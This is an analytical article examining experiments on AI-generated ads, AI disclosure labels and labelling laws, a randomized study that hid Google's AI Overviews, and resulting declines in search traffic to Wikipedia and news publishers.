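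How impressive it is that the top six were all AI-refined depends on how many of the 50 messages were. If 25 were, this would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. If 40 were, it would happen about 24% of the time. A larger group also tends to produce a better winner even when its messages are no better on average, and the winner of any noisy test is partly lucky. An advertiser still benefits from the better winner, but the 45.1% doesn't measure the difference between a typical AI message and a typical human one.

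### Videos that greet the customer by name

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested personalised video ads that would be too expensive to make without AI. They randomly divided 21,328 customers of an Indian online shop for eco-friendly products into three groups, and the shop messaged them on WhatsApp. One group received a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted each customer by name and suggested a product based on past purchases. Another received a personalised picture with text, and the third received a generic video. People wrote the scripts for the AI videos.

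The personalised videos had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points higher than the pictures and 6.5 points higher than the generic video, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). These differences are large. For example, a rise from 10% to 16.5% would mean 65% more clicks. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* gives the same numbers as percentages rather than percentage points, which makes the effect look much smaller.

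The experiment mostly measures the value of personalisation. Testing whether AI video is as good as filmed video would have required a fourth group that received personalised videos recorded by a person, which would have been too expensive. The researchers roughly estimate that 100,000 AI videos cost $220,000, including $120,000 to film a celebrity, while recording all of them individually would cost $12 million.

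The extra clicks were still not cheap. If each video costs $2.20 and every hundred videos bring 6.5 more clicks than the generic video, each extra click costs about $34. Without the celebrity's fee, a video costs $1 and an extra click about $15. That price could be worthwhile for a company selling insurance, but not easily for one selling dishwashing liquid. Video generation has probably become cheaper since the experiment.

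### Clicks and sales

None of these experiments had enough purchases to measure sales well. If 2% of the people who clicked in the beauty campaign bought something, its 4,026 clicks led to about 80 purchases, or eight for each version of the ad. A 19% gain in clicks adds no sales if the share of clickers who buy falls by 16%, and eight purchases per version are too few to detect such a fall.

Among Taboola ads meant to sell something, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between ads with AI images and other ads in the share of clicks that led to a conversion. Their estimate favoured AI images, but its confidence interval runs from about 5% lower to 46% higher. AI images therefore probably do not attract many people who click out of curiosity and leave, though the data don't show whether they bring better customers.

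*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with an online retailer, one of which tested AI-written product titles in Google ads. The titles produced no significant change in sales, the share of products that sold or the value of customers' orders. All three estimates were slightly negative.

### Who the platform shows each ad to

Platforms show different ads to different people, so an AI-made picture may get more clicks than a human-made one only because the platform showed it to people more likely to click. Exner and colleagues acknowledge, quoting earlier work, that they measured "the combined impact of advertising creative elements and algorithmic targeting". *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested 2,000 ads in 400 campaigns that did not overlap geographically, and it also treats its results as dependent on how the platform delivered the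 ads.

An advertiser buys the picture and the targeting together, so it needs to know their combined effect. But the results are hard to apply elsewhere, because another platform, or the same one a year later, will steer ads differently. Exner and colleagues got the same results when they looked only at the first days of each campaign, before the software had learned much. They estimate that AI images received about a quarter fewer impressions a day than human images, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), though they describe the numbers as similar.

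Kapoor and Kumar avoided the problem because the shop sent each WhatsApp message directly to a person the researchers had assigned at random. Of the four main studies, theirs gives the cleanest estimate of how people react to the ad itself, but it covers one shop and people who already knew it.

### When rivals use the same tools

In each of these tests, most of the competing ads were human-made. On Taboola's network, advertisers took only 3% of their images from the AI tool in the weeks after its launch. Some of the extra clicks may come from an ad looking different from the ads around it, or from people's surprise at hearing their name in a video. Kapoor and Kumar, who showed each customer only one ad, warn that the novelty may fade.

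Suppose the gain does last. Two shops each earn 20 cents per click and have a CTR of 0.5%, so a thousand impressions are worth 1,000 × 0.005 × $0.20 = $1.00 to each. If one shop switches to AI-made ads with a 19% higher CTR, the impressions become worth $1.19 to it. In a second-price auction, it outbids its rival, pays $1.00 and keeps 19 cents. When the rival adopts the same tool, both bid $1.19, so the winner pays $1.19 and keeps nothing.

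In that case the 19 cents goes to the seller of the ad space and the intermediaries. But if people click on roughly the same number of ads however good they all are, CTRs return to their original level and the seller gains nothing either. Tests that change only a few ads cannot show which outcome would occur.

### What a label does to clicks

Lee and her co-authors also ran some of their ads with a label such as "AI-generated". The labelled ads had a CTR of 2.56%, 31.5% lower than the 3.73% for human ads. The human ads in this comparison were unlabelled, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. An advertiser that has already made its ad with AI would instead compare the labelled and unlabelled versions of that ad. If the 2.56% applies to ads made entirely by AI, which had a CTR of 4.44% without a label, the label reduced their CTR by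 42%.

Other experiments also found that disclosing the use of AI can reduce clicks or sales, though less consistently. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports that disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced clicks on links in a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested AI labels on summaries of car reviews, which are not ads. On a summary that listed both strengths and weaknesses, the label raised requests for an appointment with a dealer from 2.5% to 3.0% of visits but halved purchases, from 0.10% to 0.05%. The halving is a rough figure because there were only 70 purchases in one group and 38 in the other. On summaries that listed only strengths, the label had no clear effect on purchases.

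An advertiser therefore has a reason not to label. At the beauty campaign's CTRs and 20 cents earned per click, leaving the label off an AI-made ad earns an extra $3.76 per thousand impressions. If the advertiser must label AI-made ads, a human-made ad earns $2.34 more per thousand than a labelled AI one. A small shop that saves $1,980 by using AI would still be better off until it had shown the ad about 850,000 times, so a large advertiser would do better to pay a designer. Advertisers who label their ads also lose clicks to those who don't, which may be why most of the AI-made political videos that researchers found before the midterms carried no disclosure.

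Labels may carry a penalty partly because they are rare. If almost every ad had one, people might stop noticing them, as they have with cookie notices. Ghose, in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, advises businesses to "carefully consider how and when to disclose AI involvement", though businesses increasingly have to follow laws on disclosure.

### The rules on labelling

New York has required labels since 9 June 2026 on ads that show a "synthetic performer", meaning AI-generated media that appear as a real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026). The law exempts audio ads, ads that use AI only for translation, and ads for films, shows and games that themselves feature synthetic performers. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was the law's biggest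 supporter, and the main trade body for advertising agencies opposed it. California's governor signed a similar law in September, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. The ad industry argued that the California law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

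The New York penalties are small next to the value of the clicks at stake. At $3.76 per thousand impressions, an advertiser recovers a $1,000 penalty after about 270,000 impressions and a $5,000 one after 1.3 million. With CTRs as low as those on Taboola's network, the advertiser would need about six times as many impressions. The total an advertiser would pay depends largely on how the state counts violations and how often it finds them. Neither state's law covers an AI-made picture of a sofa or a mountain, so advertisers can also avoid the label by leaving people out of their ads, but they would lose the large faces that did well on Taboola.

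Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Companies that provide AI systems must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and companies that use those systems must disclose deepfakes, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. A deepfake here is an AI-made image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or things and could pass as authentic. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises that the article covers advertising and product descriptions.

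Net Influencer reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but that there was no such delay for deepfakes. An invisible mark should not reduce clicks by itself, but it would if Meta, Google or a browser maker used it to put a visible label on the ad.

The United States has no general federal rule on labelling AI-generated content. Choi and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule deals with fake reviews. China has required both visible and embedded labels on such content since September 2025.

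## An experiment that hid Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are the main test case for the second prediction, that AI answers will replace visits to websites. They usually appear above the ordinary results and link to some of the pages they draw on. People click less when an Overview appears, perhaps because it has answered their question. But Google chooses which searches get an Overview, and it may choose ones that never led to many clicks.

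Saharsh Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and Ananya Sen, of Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by removing Overviews from some people's search pages at random. They released a first draft in April 2026 and a revision in June with slightly different numbers.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote an extension for Google's Chrome browser that records searches and clicks and can alter a results page as it loads. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants had to have a desktop computer that they used for more than surveys, with Chrome as their only browser and Google as their main search engine. The extension also checked that they had been active online over the previous 20 days. According to PPC Land, 1,065 of the 3,710 people who started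 the screening survey entered the study. The researchers excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google, because they probably search differently from most people.

Software assigned each person at random to one of three groups. The 396 people in the normal group saw Google as usual. For the 374 in the hidden group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, whenever they searched. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The researchers had registered their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the day before they started. The plan listed clicks as a main outcome and set a target of about 1,500 participants, but the three groups totalled 1,065.

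The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview to someone in the hidden group, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. Google produced an Overview for about 42% of the 70,132 searches that the normal and hidden groups made.

### What people did without the Overviews

The April draft gives these averages per search:

| | Overview triggered: normal group | Overview triggered: hidden group | No Overview: normal group | No Overview: hidden group |
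|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Sponsored clicks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The two columns on the right are a placebo test. On these searches the extension had nothing to remove, so both groups saw the same kind of page. If people in the hidden group were simply more likely to click, they would have clicked more here too. They made 0.66 clicks against the other group's 0.63, a difference small enough to be chance, so the large difference on the left must come from the Overviews.

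The researchers also swapped the two groups after the first two weeks. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, Sen told podcast host Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. People who now saw Overviews clicked less than before, and people who no longer saw them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

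The count of organic clicks includes clicks on the sources that an Overview cites, so those links do not make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen wrote in an article on the study that the links brought only about 8% of all clicks.

Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal acknowledged on the podcast that an Overview may save a few seconds that nobody remembers two weeks later. People in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings, so the survey could detect larger annoyances.

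### Which way the percentages run

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its revised abstract that, when Overviews appear, they reduce organic clicks by 39.8% and increase zero-click searches by 34.5%, relative to the page without an Overview. In rounded numbers, organic clicks fell from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, and the share of zero-click searches rose from 54% to 73%.

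Hiding an Overview raises organic clicks by about 66% and cuts zero-click searches by about 26%. Karooya, a software vendor, wrote that hiding Overviews increased clicks by 39.8% and cut zero-click searches by 34.5%, but those figures are the fall in clicks and the rise in zero-click searches when an Overview is shown. The 34.5% is a relative increase, equal to 19 percentage points.

### The effect on all searches

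Most searches in the study had no Overview, so the loss across all searches is smaller than 39.8%. The April figures for 100 searches are:

with Overviews: 42 × 0.38 + 58 × 0.63 = 52.5 clicks

without Overviews: 42 × 0.61 + 58 × 0.63 = 62.2 clicks

Overviews therefore cost websites 9.7 clicks out of 62.2, or about 16%. The revised figures, with Overviews on 41% of searches, also give 16%.

Two other figures in the April draft suggest that 16% is a reasonable middle estimate, with a few points of uncertainty on either side. Across all searches, the normal group made 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the hidden group's 0.64, but that gap includes the chance difference on searches without an Overview. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the hidden group made 7.6 more clicks each on the affected searches, about 13% of all the clicks they would otherwise have made.

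It also depends on how often Overviews appear, which varies a lot between samples. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found Overviews on 13.7% of them, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found them on 18% of the searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. The last column below assumes that an Overview reduces clicks by 0.23 per search wherever it appears, and that searches without one lead to 0.63 clicks each.

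| Sample of searches | Share with an Overview | Fall in all organic clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 5% |
| Adults' searches, March 2025 (Pew Research Center) | 18% | 7% |
| Desktop searches, early 2026 (Agarwal and Sen) | 42% | 16% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions (Xu and colleagues) | 64.7% | 24% |

The experiment's sample most closely resembles ordinary desktop searches in 2026. By this calculation, websites could have lost more than twice as many clicks to Overviews in early 2026 as a year earlier, even if Overviews had not become any better at answering questions. For comparison, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates a loss of about 5% for English Wikipedia.

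A site that gets 40% of its visits from search and earns $15,000 a month from ads would lose 6.4% of that revenue, or $960 a month, if its search visits fell by 16%. Its price per thousand impressions would have to rise from $2.50 to $2.67 to make up for the loss. The experiment did not measure revenue, and the 16% is an average over all the websites that people clicked on.

### Which websites lose the clicks

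Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the very top of the page, as more than four fifths of them did. In that position, the normal group made 0.32 clicks per search and the hidden group made 0.60. When the Overview appeared lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Moving an Overview down the page might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower on searches where people want a particular website anyway.

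The first organic result lost the most. It received 0.12 clicks per search with an Overview at the top and 0.23 without one. An Overview can take clicks by answering the question or by pushing the links down the screen. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because removing the Overview also moved the links up. In either case, a publisher that uses the opt-out required by the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) cannot expect to regain the clicks, because the Overview can stay on the page and draw on other sites.

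The type of search also matters. In the revised paper, Google produced Overviews for 53% of searches for information, 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Since 71% of all searches were for information, about nine in ten Overviews appeared on those. Each of these Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 0.26 on average, so a site that explains how to remove a wine stain is much more exposed than a shop that sells stain remover. The researchers found no clear loss on the other types of search, but they could easily have missed one. Calculating simply from these shares, I estimate that only about 1,800 searches for a website and 500 searches to buy or do something had an Overview.

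### Why the AI Mode results are only exploratory

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, about 31% fewer than the 0.52 in the normal group, and rated their satisfaction with Google more than a point lower. However, many of them left the experiment. Some uninstalled the extension, and the researchers also counted as leaving those who installed a different one that forces Google to show plain web results.

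Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in them. Those who left AI Mode may have been the ones who most wanted links. If so, the people who stayed would have clicked less than average anyway, and the 31% would be too large. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which could make the figure too small, because clicks from several questions could count towards a single search. The result is also hard to apply to people who choose AI Mode, since the extension forced it on participants for every search, including those for a shop's opening hours.

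### What the experiment could have missed

The study covers only desktop computers. The loss of clicks could be larger on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen, but figures from Mail Online, the Daily Mail's website, suggest it is slightly smaller. Mail Online reported a click-through rate 56.1% lower on desktop and 48.2% lower on mobile when an Overview appeared, according to MediaCat's *AI Overviews reduce clicks by ‘up to 66%’*.

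The participants were paid volunteers with an average age of about 38. Overviews reduced clicks by 0.32 per search among people older than 37 and by 0.18 among the rest, so the loss might be larger in an older population. The reduction was also about twice as large among people comfortable with AI tools as among others, and people who do online studies are probably more comfortable with such tools than most. These two biases have opposite effects on the estimate, and it isn't clear which is larger.

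Two weeks is long enough to see how people react to a missing Overview but not how their habits change. Sen suggested that users might learn to scroll past Overviews, or that Google might move towards something like AI Mode, which would harm websites more. Google announced changes to its AI search features on 19 May 2026, after the experiment ended. If Google removed Overviews for everybody, some people might ask a chatbot instead. The experiment could not capture that, because hardly anybody noticed that the Overviews were gone.

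The finding on sponsored clicks is weaker than the one on organic clicks because there were few sponsored clicks. The roughly 29,400 searches that triggered an Overview brought about 0.02 sponsored clicks each, or about 600 in total and 300 per group. Even if each click were independent of the others, a difference between the groups of less than about 16% could be due to chance. The experiment makes a very large fall unlikely, though. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reported that click-through rates for paid ads on searches with Overviews fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. If Overviews had caused a fall that large, it would have shown up in the experiment. Google's accounts, which report the change in paid clicks, are a better place to look for a small effect.

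### Why earlier estimates were different

Pew found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, so the rate was 47% lower on pages with an Overview. They clicked on a link inside the Overview in another 1% of visits. Including those clicks, as the experiment does, raises the rate on pages with an Overview to 9%, which is 40% lower than on pages without one.

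Google said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Pew did compare different searches, and it ran each search again in April to see whether an Overview appeared, sometimes weeks after the original search. If somebody clicked on a result that had since left the first page, Pew would have counted that person as leaving Google for another site. This may be one reason Pew's click rates are so low. In the experiment, half the searches without an Overview led to a click.

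Pew's comparison of different searches seems to have introduced little bias. In the group with Overviews hidden, people made 0.61 clicks per search where an Overview would have appeared and 0.66 on other searches, so the searches Google chose for Overviews would have drawn only about 8% fewer clicks anyway. In the normal group, a comparison like Pew's gives 0.38 clicks against 0.63, a 40% difference that is close to the 38% fall attributed to Overviews in the experiment. Pew's estimate of the relative fall was therefore about right, at least if the searches Google chose in 2025 were similar.

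*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) reports an estimate by Ahrefs, which sells search data to website owners. Ahrefs compared 150,000 search terms that had an Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. For each group, it measured how the click-through rate of the top result had changed since December 2023, before Google launched Overviews. This is a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one.

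On terms without Overviews, the rate fell from 7.6% to 3.9%. On terms with them, it fell from 7.3% to 1.6%. It would have fallen only to 3.7% if it had followed the other terms, and the 58% is the relative gap between 3.7% and 1.6%. Out of every 100 clicks the top result received in 2023 on terms with Overviews, about 49 disappeared for reasons that also affected terms without them, about 30 because of Overviews if the method is right, and 22 remained. Ahrefs' press release, *New Research* (2026), instead says Google keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that once went to top-ranking sites.

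Ahrefs' 58% figure also applies only to the top result, which lost the most clicks in the experiment too. When an Overview appeared at the top of the page, the first result in the experiment lost 48% of its clicks, not far from Ahrefs' figure. The rest of the gap could come from anything that reduced clicks more on question-like searches than on other informational searches over those two years, such as people asking ChatGPT instead. Ahrefs' earlier study, from April 2025, found a 34.5% fall, which happens to match the experiment's rise in zero-click searches.

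Click-through rates can also fall without any website losing clicks. In Seer Interactive's data, pages that Overviews cited received 398,798 clicks from 15.8 million impressions in September 2025 and 400,271 clicks from 33.1 million impressions a month later, according to WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like*. The click-through rate fell from 2.52% to 1.21% because Google showed the pages more often. The experiment avoids this problem by counting clicks per search.

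The largest estimate comes from DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail. It told the UK regulator in its 2025 response, *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, that its desktop click-through rate in the UK was 25.23% on searches without an Overview and 2.79% on searches with one, which is 89% lower. DMG Media was asking the regulator to make Google pay for content, so it had a reason to choose a striking number.

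The comparison is also between very different searches. Over 60% of the Daily Mail's organic search traffic comes from people who type its name, according to Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. Those people are likely to click through to the newspaper regardless of what else is on the page. Overviews rarely appear on breaking news, and by the time one does, interest in the story has often passed. Carly Steven, who runs search for the Daily Mail, said at a conference in October 2025 that Overviews had reduced the newspaper's total traffic by a "very, very low single-digit" percentage. Both figures can be true, because few of the searches that matter to the newspaper had an Overview and most of its readers come to the site directly.

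### Google's reply

Google says that people now search more and that the clicks it sends are better. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which people do not quickly go back. She gave no figures for either claim. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Google did not disclose how many searches lead to a click.

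The experiment is compatible with a stable total number of clicks. If Overviews removed 7% of clicks in the year to August 2025, as the table suggests for an Overview rate of 18%, about 7% more searches would have kept total clicks level. Websites would still have received fewer clicks than without Overviews. It is harder to tell whether Overviews themselves cause the extra searches. Reid said in a Bloomberg podcast interview that they do, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

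The experiment is too small to confirm or rule out Google's claim that Overviews lead people to make 10% more searches of the types that show them. People who saw Overviews as normal made 98 searches each over the two weeks, and people whose Overviews were hidden made 93. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 searches either way, while the increase Google claims would add only about four. The group with hidden Overviews had also visited Google about 10% less often before the experiment began, which could explain the gap by itself. Even if Google is right, the extra searches are unlikely to make up for the lost clicks. With 10% more searches, clicks from these types of search would fall by 31% instead of 38%. Overviews would have to cause 61% more of these searches for websites to get as many clicks as they would without them.

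The experiment has better evidence on click quality. According to Search Engine Land, Reid said in the same interview that Overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, where people open a page, take a quick fact and leave. If so, the additional clicks in the group without Overviews should have been of lower quality. But in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the site also did not differ clearly between the groups.

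This test is less sensitive than it may seem, because the extra clicks make up only about 40% of clicks on these searches in the group with AI Overviews hidden. If 18% of the other clicks were bounces and 25% of the extra ones were, the group's average would rise only to about 21%. The data are therefore evidence against the idea that most of the lost clicks were worthless, but the test could have missed a modest difference in quality. Sen also said that the researchers could not see whether visitors bought anything, and that Google may be measuring something else.

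DMG Media's data suggest the opposite of Google's claim. Its 100 top article pages with Overviews had shorter visits and more bounces than its 100 top pages without them, but the two groups were different articles, so their topics may explain the difference. For a site that sells ads by the impression, the experiment's result means the lost visits were probably worth about as much as the visits it kept, so its ad revenue from search should fall roughly in proportion to its search visits.

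## Search traffic to Wikipedia and news sites

Agarwal and Sen's experiment followed about a thousand Americans for a few weeks. If its result holds more widely, websites should be getting fewer visits from Google. Most websites keep their visitor numbers private, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, publishes a monthly count of how many people reached each article from an outside search engine. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, used the counts from December 2023 to December 2024 to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews.

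### The same article in two languages

Google gave AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not start in the European Union until early 2025. Wikimedia's traffic counts don't include the reader's country, so the researchers used language as a stand-in for country. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while 77% of German Wikipedia's comes from Germany and 77% of French Wikipedia's from France.

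The study matched 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, and 530,873 in both English and French. Matching keeps the subject the same, so a surge of interest in volcanoes should raise visits to both versions. The table gives average monthly search visits per article.

| | Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | May–Dec 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
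| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame Overviews for the whole 15.7% fall in English. But German articles lost 10.8% without them. The difference-in-differences method assumes that English would have kept the same share of its traffic as German did, 89.16%. It actually kept 84.30%:

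1 − 0.8430 ÷ 0.8916 = 5.45%

The same calculation with French gives 4.82%. The researchers get these figures from a regression, which also supplies margins of error:

expected visits = exp(article effect + month effect + β × English × after May)

The article effect is a constant for each article in each language, so an article on baseball can be permanently more popular in English. The month effect captures changes common to both languages, and β is the extra change in English after the launch. Compared with German, β is −0.0561, which is a fall of 5.45% (exp(−0.0561) − 1), with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. Compared with French, the interval for the fall is 2.2% to 7.3%.

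A 5% fall is about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no ads, so it lost no ad revenue, but the researchers estimate that an ad-funded site losing that many visits would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

### Would the languages otherwise have moved together?

The method works only if, without Overviews, English traffic would have fallen by the same percentage as German and French traffic. Nobody can observe that, but the five months before the launch provide some evidence. English traffic did not drift steadily away from traffic in either language over those months, and when the researchers treated March 2024 as the launch date, they found no fall.

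In some months before the launch, though, the gap between the languages changed by more than chance would explain. The researchers therefore calculated how much further drift would undermine their result. The fall remains statistically clear if the gap moves by itself, in every month after the launch, by up to 40% of its largest monthly movement beforehand (35% for French). If it moved by the full amount of that largest movement each month, an effect of zero could not be ruled out. That is a harsh test, since it allows eight months of drift in the same direction, but five months is also a short time for judging how the gap normally varies.

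Seasons worry me more than drift.

The period before Overviews covers winter and spring, and the period after covers mostly summer and autumn. American universities finish in May, just when Overviews arrived, while German ones teach until July. If students use Wikipedia for coursework, traffic to the English edition would fall relative to the German one in early summer even without Overviews. The month effect removes only the seasonal changes common to both languages. The pattern partly reverses in autumn, when American students go back first. Comparing the same months of 2023 would show how large this seasonal difference is.

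The estimated loss depends a lot on which language English is compared with. A third comparison, with Japanese, ends in July 2024 because Google launched AI Overviews in Japan that August. English traffic fell 15.2%, about as much as in the other comparisons, but Japanese traffic rose 1.5%, giving an estimated loss of 16.5%. Japanese students are at school until late July, so some of that gap is probably seasonal. The researchers treat this comparison only as support for the direction of the effect.

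OpenAI also released GPT-4o to free ChatGPT users in the same week as the American launch. If GPT-4o drew more people away from searching in English than in German, it caused part of the 5% loss.

### From 40% per search to 5% of all traffic

In the experiment, people made about 40% fewer clicks on searches with an Overview. The Wikipedia figure is an average over all visits from search, most of which Overviews could not have affected in 2024. Some readers lived in countries without them, about a tenth of searches worldwide go to other search engines, and Google showed Overviews on only some searches. Multiplying these shares gives the fall to expect:

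0.40 (readers in the US) × 0.90 (Google's share) × 0.18 (searches with an Overview) × 0.40 (fall per search) = 2.6%

The 18% comes from Pew's data for March 2025 and may be too high for 2024. So the 5% is about twice what the experiment would predict, although it is much smaller than 40%. One likely reason is that people mostly reach Wikipedia by searching for information, and Google shows Overviews most often on those searches. If 36% of the searches that lead to Wikipedia showed an Overview, the formula would give 5.2%. Google also extended Overviews to other countries, including Britain and India, from August 2024, so more than 40% of readers were exposed to them by the end of the year. Seasonal changes in traffic and the use of ChatGPT may account for the rest.

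Overviews have become much more common since then, so Wikipedia's loss has probably grown. The count also leaves out readers who would have arrived from Google and then followed links to other articles. Links between articles bring about 40% of Wikipedia's traffic.

Wikipedia is one of the sources that Overviews cite most often, but it still lost visits. Reddit is also heavily cited, yet a study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan discuss found increases in both comments and the number of people commenting there. This may be because people go to Reddit for discussion that a summary can't replace, whereas a summary of an encyclopedia article is often all they want.

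### How the largest news sites fared

News sites don't publish counts like Wikimedia's, so Press Gazette, a British trade magazine for journalists, uses estimates from the data company Similarweb to rank the 50 largest English-language news sites every month. Only 10 of them had more visits in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026). The New York Times was the only site in the top ten to grow, rising 11% to 684.7 million visits. Press Gazette linked this to the newspaper's subscription business. Euronews and Al Jazeera also grew, while two Indian sites, News18 and Hindustan Times, lost 58% and 50% of their visits.

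October was not unusually bad. Seven sites had grown in September and 11 in August, according to Press Gazette's *Top 50 English-language news sites in the world* (2026). In August 2025 only the newsletter platform Substack had grown, but the comparison was with August 2024, in the middle of an American presidential campaign. The midterm elections should have helped American sites in October 2026, so the widespread falls that month are more striking.

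These rankings count visits from all sources, so they don't show how much of the loss came from search. A longer analysis by Press Gazette gives both total visits and search visits for the 50 largest US news sites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*, reports that their combined visits fell 37% between July 2024 and July 2026, from 4.9 billion to 3.1 billion, and their visits from organic search fell 42%. CNN's search visits fell 61%.

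Measuring from July 2024 makes the fall in visits to news sites look larger, because a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race that month. Search brought about 31% of visits in July 2023 and 30% in July 2026. If it brought 32% at the peak, visits from all other sources must have fallen by about 35% since then. AI Overviews can't directly explain why fewer people type in a newspaper's address.

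With other visits as a control group, a crude difference-in-differences estimate of the fall in search visits beyond the general decline is 1 − 0.58 ÷ 0.65 = 11%, far below the unadjusted 42%. This may be too low, because some people who find a site through Google later return directly, so losing search visits could also reduce direct visits. The sample also omits some losses, because Press Gazette chose the 50 largest sites in 2026 and so left out any that had shrunk off the list.

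A rival explanation is that readers have moved to other services. Social media and video networks have overtaken news websites and apps, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026).

### What Chartbeat counts

Chartbeat, which sells audience software to publishers, counts pageviews directly on its customers' sites. According to its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), pageviews from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reported a similar fall of 33% for the year to November across more than 2,500 news sites, but it also used Chartbeat's data.

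That year also began at a high point. Search referrals were down only 21% since May 2023, according to *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026), so in November 2024, the month of the US presidential election, they must have been about 18% higher than in May 2023, even though Americans had already had Overviews for six months.

The decline has continued without an election to explain it. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google search traffic to publishers fell 40% year on year in Chartbeat's September data. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that the 280 media managers whom the Reuters Institute surveyed for its January report expected a 43% fall over three years.

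Search brought 12% of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, and its share fell in nine of the ten regions that Chartbeat tracks (*Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, Rijo, 2026). A share can also fall because other traffic grows, as *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) notes, but Chartbeat describes total traffic as steady. If it was, North American publishers' pageviews from search fell by 43%.

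Overviews probably caused only part of this. Based on estimates from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews removed about 7% of organic clicks in early 2025 and 16% a year later, which would reduce search traffic by about 10% over the year. News sites may have lost less than that, since Overviews rarely appear on breaking news. The other 25 to 30 percentage points must have other causes, such as AI Mode, people asking chatbots, changes to Google's rankings or less interest in the news.

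The timing also suggests that something later than the first Overviews caused the fall in search traffic. In August 2025, Chartbeat's data on 565 British and American news sites showed a stable share of traffic from search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. That figure included Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, so it could have hidden a fall in traffic from search alone. North American publishers' search share then dropped from 21% to 16% in one quarter at the end of 2025.

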